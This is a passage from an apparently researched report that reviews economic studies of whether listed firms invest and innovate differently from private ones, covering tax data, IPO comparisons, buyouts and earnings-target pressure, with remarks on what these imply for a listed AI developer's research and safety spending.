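Sales growth is a more questionable measure of investment opportunities because it also brings in cash. A private firm that struggles to borrow may invest more after a good year because it can afford to. The gap remained when the economists instead used an average Q for each industry or a Q predicted from a firm's accounts. They also studied 40 changes in state corporate taxes, since a tax cut makes the same project more profitable. Private firms invested more after cuts and less after increases, while listed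 firms barely reacted. Listed firms often operate in several states, which could weaken the effect of any one state's taxes, but those operating in a single state hardly reacted either. The tax test is persuasive because it does not rely on sales growth, though the difference between the two groups was again only marginally significant.

The most serious gap in the data is that Sageworks does not report research spending separately, so the study could not compare it between listed and private firms. When Asker and colleagues counted research as investment for listed firms but not for private ones, the difference in responsiveness shrank only from 0.091 to 0.082. It would disappear only if private firms spent less on research when their opportunities improved, which seems unlikely. Asker and colleagues also cited Bernstein's study of IPOs, in which firms produced as many patents after listing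 as before, but the patents were less novel.

But this reply is mainly about how spending changes, not how much firms spend. A listed firm that puts 15% of its assets into research every year will look like a low investor in the Sageworks comparison. The matched listed firms held 29% of their assets in cash, against 13% for the private firms, and some of the listed firms must have made large losses. Young research companies often hold a lot of cash and make large losses, so the study's headline figures may leave out the main investment of many listed firms in the sample.

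### What tax returns show about research

*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison of listed and private firms using US corporate tax returns, which record research spending and have the same format for both groups. It found that the two groups invested similar amounts in physical capital. But listed firms spent roughly 50% more on research relative to their assets than similar private firms did, and research's share of their total investment was 7.4 percentage points larger.

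The 2018 draft uses a tax authority sample of about 100,000 corporations a year from 2004 to 2014, including every one with at least $50 million in assets. The economists kept firms with assets between $1 million and $1 billion, then reweighted the private firms instead of pairing them with listed ones. If medium-sized chemical companies were twice as common among listed firms as among private ones, each private company of that kind would count double. Reweighting serves the same purpose as matching but can use many more of the private firms.

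Kawano, Patel and Rao's estimate of the difference between listed and private firms in research's share of investment fell from 11 percentage points in a summary of their 2018 working paper, *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?*, to 7.4 in the final paper. The direction of the difference did not change, but its exact size is less certain.

Feldman and colleagues also found signs of the pressure that Stein described. The research advantage of listed firms shrank, but did not disappear, when shareholders pressed harder for profit. A listing might therefore discourage some research and still be associated with more research overall.

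In a simple model from Feldman and colleagues' draft, a firm lists if the benefits, such as cheap capital, exceed the cost of pleasing impatient investors. This cost is higher for firms with long projects, but those firms may also need the most capital and so gain the most from listing. Listed firms could then have longer horizons than private ones on average, even though each would be more patient if it had the same capital without the pressure from investors. The firm that planned to invest 12% but invested 10% is an example. The tax data count against the claim that listed firms neglect research overall, but they do not show what those firms would have spent if they had stayed private.

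Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, distinguish exploratory innovation, which needs new knowledge and takes longer to pay off, from innovation that builds on what a firm already knows. Ferreira and colleagues' theory suggests that a listed firm might spend even a large research budget entirely on small improvements. Driver, Kolasinski and Stanfield (2020) tested this theory with data that separate research spending from development spending. Contrary to the theory, listed firms had greater research intensity, and they also invested more intensely in innovation of all kinds. They concluded that more innovative firms choose to list because listing eases their shortage of money. If so, much of the difference comes from which firms list rather than from the effects of listing.

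### Gas wells, oil wells and chemical plants

Studies of a single industry can compare firms that make nearly the same product and face the same prices. Natural gas is a good example because a higher gas price makes drilling more attractive, and no single producer controls that price. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined 74,670 projects in the US gas industry and found that private firms responded less than listed ones to changes in investment opportunities, the opposite of the Sageworks result.

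*Do Public Firms Invest Differently than Private Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2012 draft) also compares how listed and private firms responded to shale gas discoveries, which suddenly made drilling in particular counties more valuable. Private firms again responded significantly less than listed firms. A shortage of capital seems to be part of the reason, since private firms did adjust their drilling where projects needed little capital.

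Asker and colleagues replied that share prices react less to profit news in gas production than in most industries, so their theory would predict little short-termism there. This may explain why listed gas producers were no slower than private ones, but not why they were faster. Easier access to capital is a more natural explanation for that.

Later evidence from oil drilling differs. *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* (Song, 2025), an unpublished draft, analysed about 356,000 wells drilled between 2010 and 2023. Listed and private firms behaved similarly until the oil price collapsed in 2014 and 2015. From 2016, a $1 rise in the oil price went with 2.9% more drilling by private firms but only 1.5% more by listed ones. The gap was largest when prices were high. Listed firms also responded less than private firms backed by buyout funds, which rarely lack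 money, so a shortage of capital does not explain the gap.

Investors had reasons to want less drilling. By Song's figures, a dollar invested in listed oil and gas producers at the start of 2010 was worth $1.19 ten years later, compared with $3.01 for a dollar invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Song used a language model to classify 15,000 analyst reports and found that, after the price collapse, analysts paid more attention to investment and became more supportive of firms that restrained it. He suggests that large listed producers also hold back to avoid driving up the cost of rigs and crews.

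If that is right, the restraint may be profitable for shareholders, and the firms are not being short-termist. But the study suggests that listed firms respond to what investors want at the time, which can change within a few years. A comparison from one decade may therefore not hold in the next.

Results for the chemical industry look more like those from the Sageworks sample. Sheen collected data on chemical producers from trade reports. Feldman and colleagues describe the private firms in that data as better at timing investment to exploit changes in demand, and Song reports that the listed firms were less likely to invest and less responsive to opportunities.

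| Study | Firms or projects | Spending | Listed firms compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker and colleagues | 2,595 listed and 1,476 private US firms, 2002–2011 | Plant and equipment | Invested 3.7% of assets a year against 6.8%; less than a quarter as responsive to sales growth |
| Feldman and colleagues | US corporations, from tax returns | Physical capital and research | Similar physical investment; about 50% more research relative to assets |
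| Driver and colleagues | A large panel of listed and private firms | Research and development, recorded separately | Greater research intensity and more innovation spending of all kinds |
| Gilje and Taillard | 74,670 US natural gas projects | Drilling | More responsive to opportunities |
| Song | About 356,000 US onshore wells, 2010–2023 | Oil drilling | Similar before the price collapse of 2014–15; about half as responsive from 2016 |
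| Sheen | US chemical producers | Chemical plants | Less likely to invest and less responsive to demand |

### Why the results differ

In the two big American comparisons, listed firms spent more on research than private ones, and their only shortfall was in physical investment in the Sageworks data. This is nearly the reverse of what managers would do if they mainly wanted to raise this year's profit, because the accounting rules would lead them to cut research before factories.

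Differences in financing offer a simpler explanation for the research result. Research is hard to fund with loans because much of the spending goes on wages. If a borrower fails to repay, a bank can seize a factory but not the work of researchers who have left. Private firms in the Sageworks comparison relied more on debt, which favours spending on buildings and machines. Firms with ambitious research plans therefore have a strong reason to sell shares. Acharya and Xu's *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) studied the role of outside finance directly, and Song cites it as evidence that better access to capital helps listed firms innovate.

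This explanation is incomplete, because the two comparisons also disagree about physical investment. Both cover mostly small and medium-sized firms in overlapping years, so neither size nor period is an obvious reason. The data on private firms came from different sources, and the Sageworks data are less representative. The measure of investment may also matter. The increase in a firm's equipment is smaller when it sells or scraps old machines, so a listed firm that often replaces its machines could appear to invest little. The tax data deserve more weight on the average amount of physical investment. They cast less doubt on the finding that listed firms respond slowly where share prices react strongly to profit, because that finding concerns changes in investment rather than the average amount.

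Firms' need for capital helps to explain the gas result, and size probably matters too. In the Sageworks study, small and medium-sized listed firms typically responded slowly, but the largest tenth did not. Large companies may have cheaper finance or better-informed investors, or they may have more projects under way and so adjust more smoothly.

National financial systems also differ. Banks play a larger part in financing companies in Germany and Japan than in the United States, as Feldman and colleagues note, so private German and Japanese firms may have a better alternative to the stock market. Mortal and Reisel (2013) compared listed and private firms in Europe, and French, Fujitani and Yasuda (2019) studied the question for Japan in *Does Stock Market Listing Impact Investment in Japan?* These studies compare listing with different kinds of private finance, so even a well-measured effect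 in one country may not apply to an American technology company.

### How closely the firms resemble an AI developer

None of these samples closely matches a frontier AI developer. Matched firms in the Sageworks study had average assets of about $350 million, and the tax study's 2018 draft left out firms with more than $1 billion. Frontier AI developers are far larger. The largest listed firms in the Sageworks study are closer in size, but the study had hardly any private firms to pair them with.

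Ownership differs just as much. Controlling shareholders manage most of the larger private firms in the United States, whereas OpenAI depends on venture funds and other outside investors who expect its value to rise. Even if a listing makes a family manufacturer less patient, it may have little effect on a company whose private owners were already impatient. The oil study includes private firms backed by professional investors, but drilling a well is a shorter and more familiar project than developing a new AI system.

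The comparisons of research spending are more relevant, because AI developers also spend heavily on researchers and need a lot of outside capital. These comparisons give little reason to expect a newly listed developer to cut its total research budget. But it could increase that total while spending less on safety research, and neither the tax returns nor the data that separate research from development would show this.

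## Firms that go public or are taken private

A company's products and industry are much the same before and after its IPO, so comparing the two periods seems to avoid many of the problems of comparing different companies. But the timing of an IPO is not random. Owners like to sell when the company is doing well, and some companies list when a research phase is ending and they need money to make and sell what they have invented. In both cases, research may look worse after the listing for reasons unrelated to shareholders.

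Suppose other inventors normally cite a firm's patents 1.3 times as often as comparable patents. One lucky project raises the figure to 1.9 for a few years, the owners take the firm public, and the figure goes back to 1.3. A before-and-after comparison shows a 32% fall, but all of it is reversion to the mean and would have happened without the listing.

Firms seem to list when their innovation is near a peak. In *Going Public*, Wies and Moorman (2015) studied makers of packaged consumer goods, such as food and shampoo, and found that the share of new products that were breakthroughs peaked in the year before the IPO. To measure the effect of listing, researchers therefore need to estimate what these firms would have done if they had stayed private.

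### Firms that filed for an IPO and then withdrew

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. Before listing, a US company files a registration statement with the SEC and then spends some months marketing its shares to investors. It can withdraw at any point before the sale, and about a fifth of filers do. Bernstein compared firms that completed their IPOs with firms that filed in the same year but withdrew. Both groups had wanted to list, so they were probably at a similar stage of development.

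In his 2011 draft, he began with 5,583 completed IPOs and 1,599 withdrawn ones from 1985 to 2003, and kept the firms that successfully applied for at least one patent between three years before filing to go public and five years after. This left 1,488 firms that listed and 323 that withdrew. The two groups were similar in size, profitability and research spending when they filed, although the firms that withdrew held more cash relative to their assets. Both groups' earlier patents had received far more citations than average.

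Bernstein measured the quality of a firm's research by how often later patents cited its patents. Citation habits differ between fields and change over time, so he divided each patent's citations by the average for patents granted in the same year and technology class. A score of 2 means a patent received twice the average for that group.

The firms that withdrew might still have been weaker. If investors turned some of them away because their technology was poor, the firms that listed would do better later even if listing harmed them. Bernstein therefore used an instrumental variable, the change in the NASDAQ index over the two months after a firm filed. On average, the index had risen by 3% for firms that completed their IPOs and fallen by 6% for firms that withdrew. It is hard for a firm to wait for a recovery, because it cannot raise money privately while its filing is pending, and the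 filing eventually expires.

In the draft, Bernstein explains the method with three kinds of firm. The numbers used here are invented. Suppose that strong firms would score 2.0 for citations if they stayed private, middling firms 1.5 and weak firms 1.0, and that listing lowers any firm's score by 0.6. Strong firms always list, weak firms always withdraw, and middling firms list only if the NASDAQ rises. The three kinds are equally common, and the index is as likely to rise as to fall.

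| | NASDAQ rises | NASDAQ falls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firms | List, score 1.4 | List, score 1.4 |
| Middling firms | List, score 0.9 | Withdraw, score 1.5 |
| Weak firms | Withdraw, score 1.0 | Withdraw, score 1.0 |
| Average score | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Listing lowers a firm's score by 0.6 on average. Comparing the two columns, the average score is 0.2 lower when the index rises, and two thirds of firms list instead of one third. Dividing 0.2 by the one-third difference in listing gives 0.6. Directly comparing firms that list with those that withdraw gives the wrong answer, because their average scores of about 1.23 and 1.17 make listing look slightly beneficial.

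### Fewer citations, but as many patents

With this method, Bernstein estimated that going public reduced citations per patent by 40% over the following five years. The number of patents did not change. His 2011 draft estimated a 50% fall, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Bernstein concluded that newly listed firms turn towards more conventional projects, as Ferreira and colleagues' theory predicts. The study can't show whether the research budget itself changed, because firms that withdrew their planned listings did not have to keep publishing accounts.

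In *IPOs and Innovation*, Bernstein (2012) found that newly listed firms also bought a lot of technology by acquiring other companies, most of them private. Acquired patents made up almost a third of the firms' patents in the five years after the IPO, and they were of higher quality than the ones the firms produced themselves. A firm whose own research becomes less ambitious can therefore still end up with good technology if other companies invent it. Bernstein notes that he measured only what happens after a listing. His estimate leaves out the benefit that the prospect of an IPO may bring by persuading people to found and finance research companies.

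### How far to trust the estimate

The method fails if the NASDAQ affects a firm's later research by some route other than the IPO. A falling index might mean that technology companies have poorer ideas to pursue. Bernstein guards against this by scoring each patent's citations relative to those of other patents from the same field and year. If a fall in 1995 signalled poorer ideas in optical communications, all optical patents from 1998 should receive fewer citations, and a firm's position relative to the others should stay the same.

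He also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Once a firm has decided whether to list, later swings in the NASDAQ can't change the decision, so they should not predict the quality of its research, and he found that they did not.

A firm that lists after the market rises can probably sell its shares for more than one that lists after a fall. If the extra cash changes what a firm researches, the method will attribute some of that change to the listing. The placebo test cannot detect this, because it uses market movements from after the decision, when most firms would already have set their share price.

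The estimate also applies only to firms like the middling ones in the example, whose plans to list depended on the market. A company whose shares investors would buy in almost any conditions might react differently to being listed. In the draft's data, 95 of the 323 withdrawals came in 2000, when the dotcom boom ended, so the comparison depends heavily on one unusual year. OpenAI has put off its listing more than once, so it may be closer to the middling firms, but it is much larger than a typical company in the sample.

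Citations are a reasonable but narrow measure of a patent's value. Bernstein's draft cites earlier research in which one extra citation per patent was associated with a 3% higher market value. But he counted citations only up to the third calendar year after approval, so a discovery whose importance took ten years to emerge would look mediocre. Patent data also leave out anything a company chooses not to patent, and the consumer goods makers in Wies and Moorman's sample patented only 8.7% of their new products. Tests that catch a fault before release may never lead to a patent either.

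Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, add that a firm may change its patenting policy when it lists. Patenting more trivial ideas would lower average citations even if the research were as good as before, but it should also raise the number of patents, which did not rise in Bernstein's data. Other studies, including Acharya and Xu's, conflict more directly with Bernstein's findings, and Babina and colleagues describe the patent evidence on IPOs as mixed.

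### Inventors who leave and inventors who stay

An IPO also changes who does the research. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave firms that went public, according to a Stanford business school summary of Bernstein's work (Andrews 2013). Inventors who stayed produced less influential work than before, with the quality of their patents falling by 48%, so departures cannot explain the whole decline. The firms also hired many new inventors, which made up for part of the loss.

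Babina and colleagues used US Census records that link workers to firms, which let them study all employees rather than just inventors. They used the same NASDAQ method as Bernstein. On average, 2.3% of employees at firms that filed for an IPO left within three years for key positions at start-ups (firms no more than three years old), compared with 1.5% at listed firms overall. Completing the IPO raised the departure rate by more than five percentage points, and the effect was strongest in high-tech industries and among younger and better-paid staff.

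An effect of five percentage points is surprisingly large when the average rate is 2.3%. One possible reason is that the estimate describes firms that were sensitive to the market, whose staff may have been unusually likely to leave. Even so, the exact figure deserves some caution. The economists' records on pay and job moves also covered only 31 states, which accounted for 71% of the IPOs.

Completing an IPO raised employment by over 22% a year, on average, over the three years after filing, and the growth was more pronounced outside a firm's main industry. But newly listed firms did not hire noticeably more people from start-ups to replace those they had lost. Babina and colleagues suggest that listed firms experiment less and so need fewer entrepreneurial employees. Their evidence fits almost as well with the explanation that employees left because selling their shares gave them the money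 to start a company.

When researchers leave a firm after it goes public, the wider economy may even benefit. Bernstein found that firms that went public were more likely to produce spin-offs, and some of the bolder research may have moved there. But the loss to the original firm could be serious if the people who leave are hard to replace.

### Pressure, wealth or a change of strategy

Sudden wealth could explain much of what happened in the firms Bernstein studied. Inventors who become rich have less reason to stay, and those who stay may work less hard, especially since each now owns a smaller share of whatever they invent next. Whether share sales by Anthropic's staff have similar effects is an open question.

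Bernstein also tested whether pressure on managers mattered. In some firms the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove. If fear of losing their jobs pushes managers towards safe projects, research should suffer less in these firms. The 2011 draft reports that it did, and that inventors were less likely to leave. An inventor's new wealth should not depend on who chairs the board, so wealth alone does not explain this pattern.

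The test is only suggestive, and Bernstein said in the draft that he could not rule out the effect of inventors' own incentives. Chief executives who also chair the board may often be founders, who could attract loyal inventors and protect ambitious projects for reasons unrelated to job security. Even if he is right, the pressure he describes comes from managers' worries about their careers and need not involve quarterly earnings targets.

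Biotechnology is a useful test case because many young biotech firms have no profit to protect. Aggarwal and Hsu (2014), in *Entrepreneurial Exits and Innovation*, studied venture-backed American biotech companies founded between 1980 and 2000, tracking each until 2006. The sample included 476 companies with more than 15,400 patents, according to a summary from Knowledge at Wharton. Patent quality was highest when the firms were private and lowest when they were listed, with acquired firms in between.

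Aggarwal and Hsu used three methods to account for firms choosing how their owners cash out. They matched firms whose characteristics fell within the same broad bands, compared completed deals with deals that had failed for reasons unrelated to research, and used an instrumental variable. They favour an explanation based on secrecy. A listed firm has to tell investors how its projects are going, which makes failures public, so managers may choose projects that are less likely to fail. "If you can stay private, you feel free to experiment more," Hsu told Knowledge at Wharton.

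This resembles Ferreira and colleagues' theory. It also fits the acquired firms' position in the middle, since they can often keep a single project's failure inside a larger company. An acquisition pays staff who hold shares just as an IPO does, and sometimes faster, so if wealth alone explained the results, the acquired firms should have done about as badly as the listed ones. Aggarwal and Hsu also found that inventors leaving did not explain their results.

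Knowledge at Wharton reports that both the number and quality of patent applications fell after an IPO, while Bernstein found no change in number. Biotech firms may be a special case, since many work on a few candidate drugs for years before listing and then have to pay for expensive trials.

The most innocent explanation is a change of strategy. A private company with a good invention and little money may keep inventing because it can't afford a factory and a sales force. After an IPO it can afford both, and its best people may move from research to getting the product to customers. Citations would then fall even though nobody had given up anything worthwhile. Bernstein considered this explanation too, and the large number of acquisitions fits it.

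Each explanation accounts for some of the evidence. Wealth helps explain the departures, and a change of strategy helps explain the acquisitions. The result on board chairs is the best sign of pressure on managers, and the biotech result points to the effects of disclosure. None of the studies shows that the bolder projects firms dropped would have been worth more than they cost, so none establishes short-termism in the strict sense.

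### New products in the supermarket

Wies and Moorman counted products that reached the shops instead of using patents. They followed 207 American consumer goods firms that listed between 1980 and 2011, with 40,724 new products among them, and 158 firms that stayed private throughout. They then compared the change at each listing firm with the change at the private firms over the same years.

After going public, firms launched 12% more new products and sold each in slightly more versions, such as different flavours and package sizes. But they launched fewer breakthroughs, meaning products aimed at a new market or offering customers a substantially new benefit. They also became less likely to enter product categories in which they had no experience.

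The fall in breakthroughs is small in absolute terms because the average firm launched only 0.32 a year to begin with. For such a firm, the estimate is about one fewer breakthrough every twenty years, holding the total number of new products constant. That may still matter to a company that depends on an occasional big success.

The drop was smaller in industries where sales were growing fast, a few firms dominated, or companies spent heavily on advertising relative to research. Wies and Moorman argue that a firm in such a market can expect to keep more of the profit from a bold product, which gives managers a reason to resist pressure from investors.

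This study relies more than Bernstein's on the private firms being a fair comparison, because it has no outside influence like the NASDAQ to separate them from the firms that went public. Wies and Moorman checked 36 firms that had planned an IPO and withdrew, and found no change around the planned date, but warned that they could easily miss a change in so small a group. Their main result held when they left out the years closest to the IPO to check whether a burst of new products before the sale was producing it.

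Wies and Moorman could not separate the effect of market pressure from the effect of the new money raised in an IPO. One way would be to study IPOs in which only existing owners sell shares, because those companies come under market pressure without raising money. The researchers found only two such IPOs with usable data.

### Is going private the reverse?

If being listed makes firms cautious, leaving the stock market should make them bolder. Wies and Moorman tested this on 77 consumer goods firms that delisted. After delisting, the firms launched about a fifth fewer new products and became more likely to enter unfamiliar categories. Both changes are the opposite of what happens after an IPO. But the number of breakthroughs did not rise. Wies and Moorman could have missed a modest increase because the sample was small and breakthroughs were rare, although their estimate was close to zero.

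Buyouts give a larger sample. People have argued for decades about whether a buyout frees managers from impatient shareholders or puts them under an owner who cuts whatever does not pay quickly. Lerner, Sorensen and Strömberg (2010), in *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment*, examined firms' patents before and after 472 buyouts and found no sign that patenting fell. Later patents cited the firms' post-buyout patents more often than their pre-buyout ones. The firms kept doing the same basic kind of research but concentrated it in the areas that mattered most to them.

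The rise in citations after buyouts is the opposite of what Bernstein found after IPOs, but going private doesn't otherwise look like the reverse of going public. Firms in Aggarwal and Hsu's sample seem to have done their best work when they were free to experiment, whereas the bought-out firms narrowed their research to what they did best. If a buyout fund cancels marginal projects, average citations will rise even if the remaining projects are no better than before. Cancelling those projects may be good management, but the resulting rise in citations is not evidence of greater patience.

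Patenting held up after buyouts, despite good reasons to expect a decline. As *The Effect of U.S. Public-to-Private Leveraged Buyouts* explains, studies from the late 1980s and early 1990s linked higher debt to lower research spending, and few companies take on debt as suddenly as those in a buyout. An indebted firm may even let patents lapse to avoid the maintenance fees. The patenting result is therefore somewhat reassuring about research under buyout funds, but it is weaker evidence about other long-term spending, such as spending on preventing injuries at work.

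Lerner and colleagues' result is also open to the problem that affects simple studies of IPOs, because funds choose which companies to buy and may pick ones whose research is about to improve. Some of the patents that follow a buyout will come from work that began under the previous owners. Not every buyout takes a company off the stock market, since funds also buy private companies and divisions of larger ones.

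Even a perfect study of buyouts would not show the effect of an IPO, because a buyout does not simply reverse one. A buyout changes a listed company's owners and debts on the same day, and inventors who left after the IPO do not come back. The new owner will usually want to sell the company later, quite possibly through another IPO.

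## What executives say and do when an earnings target is near

Firms close to an earnings target are a good place to look for evidence of whether the stock market makes firms give up worthwhile spending. A firm that is one cent a share short of its forecast has the same products, managers and shareholders as it had a month earlier, but its managers now badly want to earn one more cent a share. A listing or a buyout, by contrast, changes a firm's owners, finances and strategy all at once.

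Managers can raise reported profit through accounting choices, such as recording a sale a few weeks early, or by changing what the firm does, for example by delaying a project or skipping maintenance. The second practice, which economists call real earnings management, is more worrying because the firm loses the benefits of the project or maintenance.

### What finance chiefs said they would do

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked financial executives how they respond when an earnings target is near. They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organisation, handed out paper copies at a New York conference in November 2003, and received answers from 401 firms. Most of their results describe the 312 firms they could identify as listed. They also interviewed 20 senior executives.

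One survey question asked executives what their company might do, within accounting rules, if a quarter was almost over and profit was likely to fall below the target. About 80% agreed that the company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project, even if that meant a small sacrifice in value. Far fewer said it would draw on reserves set aside earlier (28%) or change accounting assumptions (8%). Among technology firms, 90% would cut discretionary spending and 72% would delay a project.

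In another question, respondents considered a hypothetical case in which their company has a 12% cost of capital and, near the end of the quarter, finds a project of ordinary risk that returns 16%. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Respondents gave the probability that their company would go ahead, in steps of 20 percentage points from 0% to 100%.

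| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of going ahead | Respondents who put it at 40% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 13% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 34% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 39% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 45% |

The project is equally good in every row, so the drop from 80% to 59% is the effect of missing the forecast. That effect is large, but summaries of the survey tend to overstate it. Graham and colleagues write that a majority of managers would avoid a worthwhile project that caused a miss, and *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry 2023) puts the share at almost half. Only about a third of respondents to this question thought their company was more likely to reject the project than to accept it. The "majority" may come from the 55% who would delay a project.

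The average probability was lowest in the last row, although the researchers had expected it to rise there. A company heading for $1.40 will miss by a wide margin whatever it does, so it has little reason to turn the project down. Some managers may dislike reporting lower profit whether or not a target is within reach, or may assume that a company doing so badly should save its cash.

### Why they care

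Among the executives of listed firms, 86% said that meeting earnings targets builds credibility with the capital market, and 82% said it helps the share price. More than three quarters mentioned the management team's reputation, and one interviewee said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Only 40% mentioned employees' bonuses.

Executives also said in the interviews that a miss of one or two cents matters so much because investors assume any healthy company can find a couple of cents somewhere. Investors therefore take a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble, which is the trap in Stein's model. One finance chief compared their reaction to seeing a single cockroach and assuming there are hundreds more.

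The 46 private firms in the survey were slightly more likely than listed firms to say they would cut discretionary spending (86%) or delay a project (59%) to reach a target. Their reasons differed, with only 39% mentioning the share price, while 70% wanted to avoid breaking debt covenants (the financial conditions attached to their loans), compared with 27% of listed firms. The percentages are rough because the survey included so few private firms, but they suggest that a company without analysts to satisfy can still have to meet a lender's targets.

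### What the answers cannot show

The executives said only that their company "might" cut spending, so their answers don't show how often companies do this or how much they cut. The question also grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so it is unclear how many of the 80% had research in mind. Some may have been thinking of the travel budget, which interviewees also mentioned.

Only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and their firms were larger and more profitable than the average listed company. They answered soon after Enron's accounting scandal, when admitting to an operational cut may have felt safer than admitting to an accounting trick. One interviewee noted that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. But people do not usually volunteer that they destroy value, and Graham and colleagues suspect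 the true figures are higher.

The survey provides even less evidence about the total value lost. About 78% of the executives would give up value to make profits smoother from year to year, and they could describe the sacrifice as small, moderate or large. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal claimed that companies lose more value trying to meet earnings targets than investors lost in recent high-profile frauds, but answers like "small" and "moderate" can't establish that on their own.

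### Firms that land just above the forecast

Firms' reported profits support the executives' account. If profits differed from forecasts only by luck, about as many firms would just miss the forecast as just meet it. Terry compared the annual profits of American listed firms from 2003 to 2018 with analysts' median forecast from the start of each year. Firms were about 1.8 times as likely to report profits within 10% above the forecast as within 10% below it, a pattern economists call bunching.

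Bunching shows that managers influence the outcome, but not how they do it. They may have cut research, pushed customers to order early or chosen accounting methods that raised reported earnings. They can also influence the forecast. Most firms in the 2003 survey gave analysts some guidance, and many of the finance chiefs interviewed tried to steer analysts towards a number that the firm could beat. Because Terry uses forecasts from the start of the year, last-minute steering is a less likely explanation.

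To find out what firms had changed, Terry compared those just above the forecast with those just below. Let e be profit minus the forecast, divided by the firm's assets, and let A be 1 if the firm reached the forecast and 0 if it missed. For each outcome X, such as growth in research spending, he estimated:

X = α + βe + γeA + δA

The terms in e allow X to change gradually as profits improve, with a different slope on each side of the forecast. δ is the jump in X at the forecast. He gave the most weight to firms whose profits were close to the forecast.

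Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at firms that just reached the forecast than at firms that just missed. Spending in a category that includes advertising and other overheads grew 3.5 points less. Investment in buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, which fits the accounting rules, because firms deduct those costs from earnings over several years. Patenting also grew less over the next four years at the firms that just reached the forecast, so they had probably not just relabelled their research as something else.

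Terry warns that reaching a target does not cause the 4.4-point gap. Firms partly choose which side of the target they land on, and those that cut research are more likely to land above it. Suppose, for example, that 100 firms are on course to narrowly miss their targets and 100 to narrowly reach them, and all plan to raise research spending by 20%. Thirty of the firms on course to miss freeze their research budgets instead and reach their targets. The 130 firms now just above target have average research growth of 15.4%, while the 70 just below have growth of 20%.

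These numbers are close to Terry's, with a gap of 4.6 points and 1.9 times as many firms above as below. But each firm that cut research gave up 20 points of growth, while the average loss across all 200 firms was only 3 points. The gap shows that some firms cut research to reach the target, but it doesn't show how deeply they cut or how much research the whole group lost.

Managers have personal reasons to care whether their firms reach or miss the forecast. Chief executives and finance chiefs earned 3.6% more in total when their firms just reached it. Their chance of leaving in the following year was 2.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 12.3%. The interviewee who feared for his job was exaggerating the risk, but his fear had some basis.

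### What the pressure costs in Terry's model

In Terry's model, managers overspend on research for their own benefit, and boards restrain them by penalising those who miss profit targets. He estimated that these managers behave as if research cost about 9% less than it does. The penalties make them treat research as 2.4% more expensive than they otherwise would, by his estimate, which undoes part of the overspending.

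In Terry's model, removing the pressure to meet earnings targets would lower the average firm's value by about 1.25%, or $189 million. It would also raise economic growth by 4.7 basis points a year, for example from 2% to 2.047%, and output would be about 0.25% higher after five years. When Terry changed the model's assumptions or the data, the growth effect ranged from 1.8 to 6 basis points. An earlier draft, Terry (2017), put the growth effect at 0.1% a year, about twice the published figure.

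The gain that shareholders get from the pressure is partly built into the model. Boards choose whatever penalty for missing the forecast makes the firm most valuable, and they could choose none, so pressure that harms shareholders never arises. In Stein's model, the same bunching of earnings above the forecast would go with a loss to shareholders, so the bunching cannot by itself show which model is right.

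The amount of bunching, where firms report profits just above the forecast, is a poor guide to the economic damage. Managers who know their profit exactly can cut research just enough to reach the target, so many firms land just above it. In Terry's model, managers who are less sure of their profit cut research more evenly, as a precaution. Fewer firms then land just above the forecast, but the economy loses more.

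### Buying back shares to reach a target

Analysts usually forecast earnings per share, so a firm can also reach the target by reducing the number of shares. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gives the example of a company with a billion shares that is about to report $2.99 a share when analysts expect $3.00. It spends $600 million buying back 10 million shares at $60 each. This loses it about $5 million in after-tax interest, but dividing the remaining profit among 990 million shares raises earnings to just over $3.01 a share. The business has not improved, and the company has $600 million less to spend on anything else.

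The three economists used quarterly data on American listed firms from 1988 to 2010 to calculate what each firm's earnings per share would have been without any buyback. They then compared firms that would have just missed the forecast with firms that would have just reached it anyway. Because a buyback cannot move a firm from one group to the other, this method avoids part of the sorting problem in Terry's comparison. Firms that would have just missed the forecast had about a 3.5% chance of doing a buyback big enough to add at least a cent to earnings per share, compared with under 1.5% for firms that would have just reached it.

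Over the following year, firms that made these buybacks reduced their capital spending by about 10% of the sample average, their workforce by about 5% and their research spending by about 3%. Firms that were short of money, or whose shareholder documents did not mention earnings per share, had a much smaller jump in buybacks, and their investment and employment changed little or not at all. That makes it more likely that the buybacks caused the cuts.

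Physical investment fell most here, while in Terry's comparison it hardly changed. This is probably because a buyback takes cash. Cancelling a factory does little for this quarter's profit, but it saves the full cost of construction in cash. An executive who needs profit will therefore consider cutting research, while one who needs cash may consider cutting construction.

Share buybacks are less useful to young technology companies trying to meet an earnings target. If a firm is making losses or its share price is very high compared with its profit, a buyback can lower earnings per share instead of raising them. A newly listed AI developer under pressure would be more likely to cut costs or hurry sales.

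### Were the abandoned projects any good?

This behaviour is short-termism in the strict sense only if the firms gave up spending that was worth more than it cost. Almeida and colleagues found that, on average, buybacks made to reach a target did not harm shareholder value or the firms' return on assets. Firms that cut investment or jobs in the same quarter did somewhat worse, and their share-price reaction to the profit announcement was 0.23% lower than that of firms that found the money elsewhere. But firms choose how to pay for a buyback, and those that had to cut may already have been weaker.

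Gunny (2010) looked at how firms that just reach their targets perform later, which is another way to judge whether the cuts did damage. Good later results would be reassuring, but they would not prove that the cuts were harmless. In Terry's model, stronger firms have bigger research budgets and can find the missing profit more easily, so they make up a larger share of the group just above the target. Their sales and profits stay higher in later years despite the loss of research they would otherwise have done.

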